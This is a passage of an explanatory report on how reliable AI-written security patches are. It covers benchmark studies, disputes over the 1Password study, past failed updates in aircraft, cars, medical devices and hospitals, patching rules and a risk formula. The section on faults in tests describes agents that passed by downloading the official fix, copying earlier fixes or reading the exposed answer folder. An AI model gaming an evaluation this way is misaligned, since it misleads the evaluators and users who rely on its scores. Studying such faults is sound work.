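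Their example from the programming language PHP shows what such a test can catch. PHP's `range()` function builds a list of values between two endpoints. To check whether both endpoints were text, it added up the internal code numbers of their types. Some mixed pairs had the same total as two pieces of text. One such pair was a number and an empty list, so `range(9.9, [])` made PHP read non-text data as text and crash.

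PHP's maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch adds a check just before PHP reads the text and raises an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept `range(9.9, '0')`, turn the text `'0'` into a number and count down from 9.9. The defensive patch rejects that call, so any program that relies on it would break. Only the maintainers' new test distinguishes the two patches.

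Le and colleagues ran three Claude models through the same open-source agent, OpenCode:

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes the maintainers' new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of Opus 4.7's crash-stopping fixes (33 of 101) failed the maintainers' test. Based on its 94.6% score on existing tests, the regression rate would be only about 5%, but the `range()` patch would also have passed those tests. The 60.7% score can understate the quality of the patches, because a maintainer's test can be too narrow and reject a reasonable fix that works differently. Le and colleagues regard it as a lower bound.

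Manual review of patches gives broadly similar results. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. Its organisers planted the flaws by hand, so no model could have memorised a fix. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* compared agents on 63 crashes from the competition and reviewed their patches manually. In an earlier study, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had correctly fixed 33 of the crashes (52%). The best combinations of agent and model in early 2026 fixed about 45 (71%).

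Team Atlanta also reports a "semantic correctness rate", which rose from about 62% to about 80%. If that means the share of correct patches among those that passed the automatic checks, roughly 53 patches passed in the earlier study and 56 in the later one. A count of passing patches would then miss most of the increase in patches that worked. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between agents mean little.

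For ordinary bugs, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a similar gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to judge patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. The patches came from agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected about half. Fewer than half may have been broken, because a maintainer can reject a working patch for its style. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer would.

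### The dispute over complex vulnerabilities

Some flaws need coordinated changes in several places, and an agent that traces one crash to one line of code is likely to miss some of them. In August 2026, 1Password, which makes a password manager, tested two models on six vulnerabilities whose complete fixes each required changes across several files, functions or code paths. They were "Copy Fail" in the Linux kernel and flaws in Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, and two AI tools, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. The vulnerabilities were so new that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

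The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each vulnerability, 1Password gave each model nine different prompts in three working set-ups and repeated every combination 20 times, which comes to 540 patches. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, describe the set-ups. The model had one attempt in the first, could revise its patch with the help of a checking tool in the second, and explored freely in the third. That made 6,480 patches in all. The researchers excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix, and graded the other 6,080:

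- 26.0% removed the flaw and caused no other damage.
- 20.1% removed the flaw but changed behaviour that had nothing to do with it, for example by rejecting valid inputs.
- 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new vulnerability, or both.

1Password had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean.

When the prompt contained carefully checked guidance, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when it contained wrong information about the cause or the repair. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a blog post that is hostile to the study but cites the August paper closely, gives 65.0% for correct guidance and 15.2% for wrong guidance. Since the figures for wrong guidance agree, the 31% and 65.0% figures are probably based on different definitions of correct guidance. A false bug report can therefore lead an agent to write a bad fix.

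More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile, meaning that they blocked a route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. In Spring AI, for example, an attacker could send text that the software ran as a command. Both models often filtered out suspicious characters, but a different input might get past the filter. A proper fix would have replaced the component that ran the text with a restricted one. Keith Hoodlet, who co-wrote the study, told eSecurityPlanet in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* that about 17% of the clean patches remained after removing fragile ones. The figure is probably 17% of all patches, because 26% were clean and removing a third of those leaves about 17%.

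#### The reply from Trail of Bits

On 15 September the security firm Trail of Bits (2026) replied in a post, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. Wheeler summarises the firm's objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts told the agents to apply a wrong fix, and some forbade them to test their work. 1Password had also left both models on their default reasoning settings instead of the highest available. Trail of Bits reviewed the patches, excluding those that seemed to come from the official fix, and found that 2,634 of 3,067 (86%) blocked the exploit 1Password had supplied.

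The objection to the prompts is strong. Telling a model to apply the wrong fix doesn't measure how well it can repair software, and few engineers would forbid an agent to run tests. 1Password responds that developers do sometimes give an agent wrong information. That is true, but its 26.0% figure then depends on how many of the prompts were misleading.

The 86% figure means that the models usually blocked the supplied exploit, but the mruby patch passed the same kind of test without removing the flaw. A complete fix has to block the exploit, so at most 86% of the fixes in that set were complete, and the real share could be much lower. The figure also doesn't measure regressions.

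Trail of Bits has a stake in the argument because it works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, which uses AI to write fixes for open-source software. Another critic, Hussain (2026), who used to work for Trail of Bits, objected in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* to the paper's arithmetic errors and its neglect of earlier research. Those faults are embarrassing, but they do not change the patch counts.

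#### How far to trust the grades

The grading is a more serious problem. According to flyingpenguin, 1Password used the two models it was testing as graders, and the models' verdicts matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

The grading went wrong on Copy Fail because 1Password gave the graders the kernel maintainers' first fix as the correct answer. That fix contained an off-by-one error (a miscount by one), which the maintainers corrected in the next commit. 248 AI patches repeated the error (129 from ChatGPT-5.5 and 119 from Opus 4.8), and the graders caught only 24 of them. The paper reports that 4.5% of all patches introduced a new vulnerability. Including the 224 that the graders missed would raise that to about 8%. In Chrome, roughly 40% of the patches with the right overall design had moved the flaw to another part of the code, and the graders passed many of those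 as clean.

These grading errors make the models look better than they were, the misleading prompts make them look worse, and there is no good reason to think the two effects cancel out. The 26.0% is therefore best read as a rough result for hard flaws and unreliable instructions, not as a general failure rate for AI fixes.

1Password revised the study on 26 October. It kept the headline figures but added the phrase "complex, novel vulnerabilities" to the summary's title. In the summary, the company now concedes that the constraints it chose may have limited what the agents could do, and asks whether better checking would change the results. Anthropic had told 1Password that such checks should run the patched program, not only inspect the code, and that experts should do the final review. 1Password has published all 6,480 patches, so others could grade them again.

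A single attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, not including the cost of confirming that the patch is right. Wheeler quotes the paper's argument that a reviewer who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written a good one. If so, cheap patches for complex flaws may not save much work.

### Faults in the tests themselves

A score can also be wrong because of how the researchers set up the test. Le and colleagues found several faults that let an agent pass without solving the problem:

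- **Web search.** Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to repair a flaw in a Go compression package. It went online, downloaded the official fix within its first four steps, and followed it.
- **Project history.** The same agent and model searched the stored history of an HTML-cleaning package for an earlier fix to a related bug, then copied it almost line for line. A human developer would sensibly have done the same, but this makes the score useless as a guide to new flaws.
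- **Exposed answers.** In one early set-up, the agent could read the folder that held the official patch. Its own changes came out identical.

Other faults caused good work to be scored as failure. Claude Code sent each command to a second model for a safety check before running it, but the researchers' system had no connection to that model. Every command stalled for about two minutes, and a slow project could run out of time. In another case, the agent correctly fixed a flaw in the Fiber web framework and then improved the project's test file. The maintainers' test changed the same lines, so the two edits conflicted and the scoring program recorded a failure. The faults each affected between about 5% and 32% of cases in a full run.

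Adding help to the task description also improved results, but it helped the agent stop crashes more than it helped its fixes pass the maintainers' tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.0, instructions for building and testing the project raised the share of C/C++ crashes that the agent stopped from 72% to 92%, while the share whose fixes passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%. For bugs in Go, a proof of concept written as a readable program raised the share of crashes stopped from 69.4% to 95.2%, and the share whose fixes passed the maintainers' tests from 41.9% to 48.4%.

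Le and colleagues examined five existing benchmarks for AI agents, and each had at least one of the faults on their list. These faults can also affect new models, because some developers train them on patches that passed. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses the findings to suggest questions for anyone buying a repair tool, such as whether the agent had internet access during the test and whether the score required passing the maintainers' tests or only stopping the crash.

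### Comparing AI with people

These failure rates do not establish that AI is several times worse than humans at writing fixes, because most of the AI and human figures measure different things. The human figures describe fixes that had already passed review and entered a real product, while most of the AI figures describe first attempts that nobody had reviewed. PatchBench also counts a fix as a failure if it mishandles a single generated input, which is a stricter test than any study of human fixes in the previous section applied.

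1Password didn't test human developers on the same six vulnerabilities. The paper does contain two human fixes for comparison, as flyingpenguin points out, and both were defective. One was the kernel maintainers' repair of Copy Fail. The other came from the developers of the web server freenginx, who replaced a Trail of Bits patch with one of their own that let any client crash the server. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often human fixes fail.

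The closest match is Trail of Bits' October review of every patch that its engineers had written for Patch the Planet and that maintainers had accepted. The engineers used Codex, though the firm doesn't say which model was behind each patch. The firm confirmed 21 regressions among just over 130 accepted changes, a rate of about 16%. Sixteen broke a function, four broke the project's build or tests, one slowed the program down, and none removed a security protection.

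Trail of Bits counted only new defects that a real user or attacker could reach. That is close to the definition of "new error" in the analysis of 682 open-source projects, which found a rate of about 5% for human security fixes. However, that analysis counted only mistakes that a later commit mentioned. Trail of Bits had an AI agent search every patch for regressions and demonstrate each one by running the program before and after the change, and then had an engineer check the result. A search like that would surely find new errors in more than 5% of human fixes too.

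The 16% rate may still be too low. One run of the agent produced 58 suspected regressions, of which the engineers confirmed 21, and each further run produced new ones to check. But the rate is 13% without the four build and test regressions, which an operator who installs a finished program may never notice.

This evidence can't show whether a reviewed AI fix is riskier than a reviewed human one. That would require running the same search on human fixes to the same projects, ideally fixes for similarly difficult flaws.

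An operator can still use the 16% as a starting estimate. Suppose that the bedside-monitor company from the previous section has installed 40 fixes written with AI and reviewed by its engineers, and 2 of them caused regressions. If it gives the borrowed rate the weight of 20 fixes, as before, that adds 3.2 regressions:

```text
estimate = (3.2 + 2) / (20 + 40)
         = 5.2 / 60
         = 8.7%
```

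If the company started from the 10% it used for human fixes, the result would be 6.7%. The 8.7% applies only to fixes that a person has reviewed. If the company lets an agent install its own fixes, it needs a higher starting rate, because maintainers had already rejected an unknown number of bad patches before Trail of Bits started counting.

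## What a bad fix can do in aircraft, hospitals, cars and power grids, and what the rules require

An operator who has estimated how often fixes go wrong also needs to know how much harm a regression would do. Past failures are the best guide. As far as anyone has reported, people wrote all the software changes described below without AI. Some of the changes added something instead of fixing a defect, but they also broke equipment that people depended on.

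### The Airbus A320 software

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in clear weather and smooth air, when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigator BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is leading the investigation, and the unofficial index NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces its account.

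An A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs). They turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. If one fails, the other can take over. The incident first appeared to be an ordinary hardware failure. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) attributed it to a malfunction in the second ELAC, which technicians had replaced.

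Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) gave a different explanation, announcing that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls rely on. The alert it sent to airlines that day, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), traced the weakness to the ELAC B computer when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software versions on the same computer were safe.

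L104 was supposed to make the aircraft safer. Its purpose was to reduce the risk of pilots losing control in flight, according to AeroMorning.

Airbus told airlines to return each affected aircraft to the previous version, L103+, before its next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this compulsory the same day with an emergency order, *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did the same. An airline could still fly an uncorrected aircraft to a maintenance base, in at most three flights and without passengers.

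On many aircraft, technicians could load L103+ into one computer, check its part number, and then do the same for the other. On the rest, they had to replace both computers with units that already ran L103+. Airbus allowed three hours of labour per aircraft. *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) distinguishes about 1,000 older aircraft from the majority, which needed only a simple update from the cockpit.

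The rollback was quick. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the work. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 aircraft might need it, at a labour cost of $255 each, or $140,250 in total. This estimate excludes the cost of replacement computers and cancelled flights. Centre for Aviation's *South Pacific airlines report impacts from A320 Family ELAC software issue* (2025) reported that Jetstar had to correct 34 of its 86 A320s and cancelled about 90 flights, while Air New Zealand cancelled 27.

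#### How much is known about the cause

Airbus has been more definite about the cause than the investigators have. The NTSB says only that Airbus identified "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor, and its investigation remains open. In July 2026, EASA replaced its emergency order with *AD 2026-0134*, which still calls the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention solar radiation. Airbus's finding that L104 has a dangerous weakness justified the recall, but it does not prove that radiation caused the JetBlue incident.

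Engineers have also wondered how new software could make the same hardware more sensitive to radiation. A high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, in a computer's memory. This happens more often at cruising altitude, where less air overhead absorbs the particles, so aircraft computers have ways to detect or correct such errors. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among system-safety engineers, one contributor suggested that a condition the new code checks could in theory be more vulnerable to these errors than anything in earlier versions.

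An invented example shows how that might work:

```text
Old version, every cycle:   read sensors -> calculate limit -> use limit
New version, once:          read sensors -> calculate limit -> store limit
             every cycle:   use stored limit
```

If a particle corrupts the limit, the old version replaces it at the next calculation, a fraction of a second later, while the new version keeps using the wrong value until something recalculates it. Both versions would pass a test without radiation. The official documents don't show that L104 contained a fault like this. Another message, in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, quotes Thales, the maker of the ELAC, as telling Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

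Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales. Their lawyers argue that the French investigators pointed to a switchover between the two ELACs instead of radiation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The French notice says the drop probably happened during a switchover, but it relies on preliminary US data and gives no reason for the switchover. Corrupted data in one computer could have caused it. The passengers also allege that JetBlue knew about a recurring autopilot problem across its fleet, which no investigator has confirmed.

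Returning to L103+ meant giving up whatever protection L104 had added. EASA's July order still bans L104 on the affected aircraft but lets airlines move from L103+ to later versions that Airbus has approved for those aircraft.

### Cars, medical devices, hospital computers and a reactor

In October 2021, Tesla sent a new version of its driver-assistance software over the air to 11,704 cars in a public test programme. A communication failure between two chips in the onboard computer could make the cars give false collision warnings or brake when nothing was in the way. Sudden braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end crash. According to Tesla's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, drivers began complaining the day after the release. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency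 braking, so those drivers briefly lost safety features that had worked before the update. Tesla released a corrected version the next day and knew of no crashes or injuries.

In February 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of the iPhone app that connects to its insulin pumps. The app could repeatedly crash and restart. Each restart made it exchange more data with the pump, which drained the pump's battery and could stop insulin delivery. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths by mid-April, and gave the recall its most serious classification. The faulty code was on the phone, so a safety review limited to the pump's software could have missed it.

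Medical devices also provide one of the few published estimates of how often installing a fix fails. In 2017 the FDA approved new firmware, the software built into a device, to close security flaws in Abbott pacemakers. About 465,000 patients in the United States had one of these pacemakers. Based on earlier updates, Abbott expected 0.161% of installations to be incomplete and return the pacemaker to its old firmware, 0.023% to erase the patient's settings, and 0.003% to disable the device completely. At those rates, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would have caused about 750 incomplete installations, 107 cases of lost settings and 14 disabled pacemakers.

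The update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker kept the heart at a fixed 67 beats per minute. For patients who depended on the device, the FDA told doctors to consider doing the update where they could provide temporary pacing if it failed. The FDA also advised against replacing the pacemakers by surgery, because nobody knew of an attack on any patient's device.

The largest failure began on ordinary office computers on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows machines a file of new threat-detection data. The data caused CrowdStrike's software to read the 21st item in a list of 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed about 8.5 million machines. Many could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to start them in a recovery mode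 and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's customers took ten days to bring about 99% of their machines back.

Some of those machines belonged to hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) checked network services at 2,232 US hospitals and found disruption at 759. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly supported patient care. CrowdStrike disputed the study because the researchers had not confirmed that the affected hospitals used its software, and Microsoft's cloud service had a separate outage around the same time. These objections weaken the count, but hospitals certainly lost services. Mass General Brigham in Boston cancelled non-urgent operations and appointments that day. The study did not measure injuries or deaths.

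A much smaller update shut down a nuclear reactor at the Hatch power station in Georgia in 2008. An engineer updated a computer on the plant's business network that collected data from the control system. When the computer restarted, it reset the corresponding data in the control system. The safety system treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut the reactor down. The grid lost a large generator for 48 hours, but the safety system had worked as intended and nobody was hurt.

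### What sets the cost of a bad fix

| Case | Systems affected | Result | Time before withdrawal or recall | How the operator recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus L104 | About 6,000 aircraft | 22 minor injuries on one flight; cause still under investigation | 29 days after that flight | Return to L103+, about three hours' labour per aircraft |
| Tesla driver assistance | 11,704 cars | False warnings and braking; no known injuries | About a day | New version over the air, two days after the bad one |
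| Tandem app | Pumps linked to version 2.7 on iPhones | 224 reported injuries | Weeks | Users installed a new version of the app |
| CrowdStrike data | About 8.5 million computers | Loss of services, including in hospitals | 78 minutes | Often by hand, over as long as ten days |
| Hatch update | One reactor | 48-hour shutdown | Immediate | Plant restarted |

Severity depends on what the software controls. In a weather app, the Tandem app's restart bug would only have drained the phone's battery. An operator has to estimate both the typical result and the worst plausible one. For L104, the only known event was a four- or five-second drop, but Airbus acted because the worst case was structural failure.

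A bad fix does more harm when it affects many systems, especially if they all fail at the same time. Hospital staff can usually switch to another computer when one breaks, but not when an update has crashed every computer on the ward. Similarly, having two ELACs on an A320 protects against a broken part in one of them, but much less against a software weakness that both share.

A fault that appears only in rare conditions takes longer to detect. Suppose the JetBlue incident was the only failure L104 had caused in 6,000 aircraft. If Airbus had first tried the software on 100 of them for the same length of time, it would have had about a one in sixty chance of seeing the failure. A trial without failures is therefore weak evidence that a rare fault is absent, although a staged rollout can still limit the number of aircraft at risk.

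Obvious faults can therefore do less harm than subtle ones. If a fix makes a bedside monitor's screen go blank, a nurse will notice within minutes and fetch another monitor. But if a fix silences the alarm for one unusual heart rhythm, the hospital may install it on every monitor and use them for months before a patient is harmed. A manufacturer that judges severity by how dramatic a fault looks would wrongly rank the blank screen as worse.

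A safe state is a condition in which equipment can stop doing its job without hurting anyone. The Hatch reactor had one, so a serious misreading of its cooling system led to lost electricity instead of an accident. A car is in a safe state when parked, but not when it brakes unexpectedly at speed. An A320 at cruising altitude can't switch off its flight controls. An insulin pump is in between, since a patient can manage without it for a short time if somebody notices that it has stopped.

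Rollback helps only if the broken system can still accept the old version. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in little more than an hour, but that didn't help machines already stuck in a crash. Airbus had a better option because L103+ was already approved, had been in service, and fitted the existing computers. An operator should also count the time it takes to reach every unit. At three hours per aircraft, 6,000 aircraft need 18,000 hours of labour. Airlines finished in days because maintenance crews around the world worked at the same time.

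These factors determine how much harm a bad fix can do. An operator has to weigh that harm, and the chance of a regression, against the danger of leaving the defect in place.

### What the rules require

Most rules about software changes are either security rules, which limit how long an operator can leave a known flaw unfixed, or safety rules, which require a manufacturer to show that a change has not made the equipment dangerous. The table below lists the main examples in each sector.

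| Rule | Deadline | Evidence and approval | Can mitigation replace the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: EU and US certification rules, with the software standard DO-178C | None for ordinary changes; an airworthiness directive sets its own | Analysis of what the change affects, then renewed verification of those parts. The regulator, or for some changes an approved design organisation, approves it | Only if the directive allows it or the regulator approves an alternative |
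| FDA rules and guidance on device software | No general deadline. For security flaws with uncontrolled risk, guidance refers to 30 days to notify users and 60 to fix | Manufacturer verifies and validates the change. It needs new FDA clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes, if it lowers the risk to an acceptable level |
| UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software updates | None | Certified update process, compatibility checks and records. Changes that affect approved systems may need further type approval | Not covered; the related Regulation 155 requires mitigation of cyber threats in a "reasonable timeframe" |
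| NERC CIP-007 for the North American grid | Assess new security patches at least every 35 days, then act within another 35 | Dated records; a senior manager or delegate must approve changes to a mitigation plan's timetable | Yes, with a dated plan |
| IEC 61508 on electronic safety systems | None | Authorised request, impact analysis, and renewed verification and validation that depend on the safety level | It does not set patching duties |
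| IEC 62443-2-3 on industrial patch management | No binding deadline; the operator sets priorities by risk | Supplier checks compatibility; operator tests and authorises the patch | Yes |
| CISA's June 2026 directive for US federal agencies | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next major upgrade | Assessment of four risk factors; a search for signs of intrusion in the most serious cases | The patch is the default, but taking a system off the public internet can extend the deadline |

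These documents differ in legal force. Aviation rules and CIP-007 are mandatory for the organisations they cover. UN Regulation 156 applies in countries that have adopted it, including those of the European Union, but not in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and recall them if problems emerge. The two IEC documents are voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires them, and IEC 62443-2-3 is a technical report that gives recommendations.

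IEC 61508 calls for more testing of a change as the danger rises. The standard assigns safety functions to four safety integrity levels. At every level, it highly recommends analysing the effects of a change and rechecking the changed module. From level 2 upwards, it also highly recommends rechecking any other modules the change affects. At levels 3 and 4, it highly recommends revalidating the complete system as well, so a one-line fix to the controller that shuts down a chemical plant can mean validating the whole system again.

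The vehicle rule, Regulation 156, also covers installation. A manufacturer has to show that a car has enough power to complete an update, and that an interrupted update will either restore the old version or leave the car in a safe state. The car must prevent driving during an update if it would be unsafe. These requirements deal well with failed installations, but preventing the successful installation of bad software, as in the Tesla case, depends on the manufacturer's testing.

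Under FDA guidance, a manufacturer probably does not need new clearance for a change made only to strengthen a medical device's security, provided that the change has no other effect on the device. The security company Claroty therefore overstates the requirement when it writes that healthcare organisations need FDA approval to install security updates on medical devices. Hospitals do normally have to wait for the manufacturer to validate an update, which can take a long time even when the FDA has nothing to approve.

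#### The new federal deadlines

The CISA directive has the shortest deadlines in the table. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) applies to US civilian federal agencies, which must meet its timetable from 7 December 2026. It gives attackers' use of AI as one reason for faster patching. Four questions set the deadline:

- Can someone reach the system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used?
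- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA answers the last three questions for each flaw, so an agency has to answer only the first. That is also the answer the agency can change, by taking equipment off the internet. *CISA BOD 26-04* (Petrunov, 2026) lists the deadline for all 16 combinations of answers. The table below rearranges the deadlines to show what an agency gains by taking a system off the internet.

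| Already used in attacks | Attack can be automated | Attacker's control | Deadline if on the internet | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus intrusion check | 3 days, plus intrusion check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus intrusion check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
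| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes a stricter version of the rule, with a three-day deadline for any flaw that attackers have used and that gives total control. That conflicts with the third row of the table, for a system off the internet. Petrunov's version is probably right, because it matches a CISA official's statement, reported by AFCEA, that flaws with at least three of the four dangerous attributes need a patch within three days.

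Taking a system offline usually gives an agency more time to fix a flaw, but it doesn't help with the worst flaws, because an attacker already inside the agency's network could still use them.

Few flaws should get the shortest deadline. In CISA's first analysis at a large agency, only 1% of vulnerability instances did, according to Tenable, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But none of the four questions covers what would happen if the patch failed. A web server and a machine that keeps a patient alive could have the same answers and so the same deadline.

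The directive does cover some physical equipment. The security company Nozomi Networks explains in a guide for federal agencies that the directive applies to industrial and connected devices wherever they are part of an agency's information system. It adds that operators often have to delay patches to industrial equipment until the next maintenance period. This difficulty is real, although Nozomi has an interest in pointing it out because it sells tools for monitoring such equipment.

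### When patching quickly conflicts with verification

Suppose a hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs has infusion pumps that count as part of a covered information system. Attackers begin using a flaw in the pumps that can be exploited automatically and gives them total control. The hospital has three days to deal with it. The manufacturer writes a fix on the first day, perhaps with AI, but needs three weeks to validate it on every pump model. Installing the fix before it is validated risks a regression like the guard that rejected a rate of 0.5 ml per hour, but waiting means missing the deadline and leaving the pumps open to attack.

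Isolating the pumps from the network may be safest for patients, but taking them off the public internet would not extend the deadline for this flaw, and the hospital would have to ask CISA for help. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, says the directive treats the patch as the default remedy and tells agencies to contact CISA about "special use cases" in which a patch is severely difficult to install. The firm calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

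For the most urgent flaws, CISA's accompanying guidance leaves even less time for testing. It recommends collecting evidence of any intrusion and then applying critical patches within 2 to 24 hours after CISA adds the flaw to its list, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. That may be possible on an office laptop with a good rollback, but it is hardly enough time to test a medical device properly.

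Cloud providers have a clearer alternative to full remediation. FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that certifies cloud services, lets a provider mitigate a flaw until attackers can no longer automate an attack on it or reach it from the internet. The directive then does not require full remediation. A similar option for medical and industrial equipment would let a hospital isolate its pumps while the manufacturer finished testing, without treating each case as an exception.

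The grid rule already works this way. A utility can take up to 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or write a mitigation plan. Under such a plan, the utility could isolate a protective relay, the device that disconnects a faulty power line, until engineers have tested the patch during scheduled maintenance. But the utility's own senior manager can approve an extension, so a temporary measure could last for years. A related grid standard, CIP-010, requires checks that a change has not damaged security controls, but those checks alone would not show that the relay still disconnects the line in time.

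For cars, the conflict depends on which system the fix changes. A manufacturer can often correct the entertainment system without changing anything that regulators have approved. A security fix to the brake controller might need further type approval, even though Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to deal with the threat in a reasonable time. Neither rule sets a fixed number of days, which gives the manufacturer some flexibility to get approval and still meet Regulation 155, but also lets it delay.

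Aviation regulators can remove the conflict by grounding the aircraft. EASA and the FAA could demand a correction before the next flight because an A320 on the ground is safe from a flight-control fault, however expensive the delay. The FAA issued its order without the usual public comment period. The regulators didn't have to rush new software through certification because an earlier version, L103+, was available. If every earlier version had shared the weakness, Airbus would have had to write and verify a new one while thousands of aircraft waited. A hospital can't stop treating patients for that long, so it needs replacement equipment or a mitigation ready before it needs the fix.

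## Deciding whether a fix is worth its risk

A fix is worth applying if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

```text
e·q·D  >  s·H + m·M + C
```

A fix is worth installing if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected harm it causes plus the cost of installing it.

- `e` is the fix's efficacy, the probability that it fully removes the defect.
- `q` is the chance that the defect will cause harm during a chosen period if nobody fixes it. For a security flaw, this is mostly the chance of a successful attack.
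- `D` is the size of that harm.
- `s` and `m` are the chances that the fix introduces a serious or a minor regression.
- `H` and `M` are the costs of a serious and a minor regression.
- `C` is the cost of installing the fix, such as staff time and hours without the equipment.

`D`, `H`, `M` and `C` need a common unit. It could be money, injuries, days of lost service or an arbitrary scale.

### A worked example

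Suppose a hospital's infusion pumps have a security flaw, and the hospital is looking 30 days ahead. The table compares a fix that the manufacturer has tested thoroughly with a weaker one. The numbers are invented, and the costs are in arbitrary units.

| Input | Well-tested fix | Weaker fix |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy, `e` | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of harm in 30 days, `q` | 1% | 1% |
| Harm from the defect, `D` | 1,000 | 1,000 |
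| Chance of a serious regression, `s` | 0.7% | 2% |
| Cost of a serious regression, `H` | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a minor regression, `m` | 6.3% | 18% |
| Cost of a minor regression, `M` | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of installing, `C` | 0 | 0 |

```text
Well-tested fix
  benefit = 0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000              = 9
  cost    = 0.007 × 1,000 + 0.063 × 20 + 0  = 8.26    -> apply, barely

Weaker fix
  benefit = 0.6 × 0.01 × 1,000              = 6
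  cost    = 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.18 × 20 + 0    = 23.6    -> do not apply
```

Only one regression in ten is serious in this example, but serious regressions account for 7 of the 8.26 units of cost for the well-tested fix. A hospital that knew only the total regression rate of 7% could badly misjudge whether to apply the fix. If half of the regressions were serious, the cost would be 35.7 units and the fix would be a bad choice.

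The next table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others held still, to reverse the answer.

| Input | Reject the well-tested fix if it is | Apply the weaker fix if it is |
|---|---|---|
| `e` | below 0.83 | no value is high enough |
| `q` | below 0.92% | above 3.9% |
| `D` | below 918 | above 3,933 |
| `s` | above 0.77% | below 0.24% |
| `H` | above 1,106 | below 120 |
| `m` | above 10% | no value is low enough |
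| `M` | above 32 | no value is low enough |
| `C` | above 0.74 | no value is low enough |

The hospital can be fairly confident about rejecting the weaker fix. Even if it always removed the flaw, its benefit would be only 10 units, while its serious regressions alone would cause 20 units of harm. The decision on the well-tested fix is very close. It would change if `s` were 0.78% instead of 0.7%, and a manufacturer would need records of tens of thousands of fixes to tell those rates apart. Assuming that installation is free also makes the fix look better than it is, since a technician probably has to visit every pump.

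#### Adding mitigation

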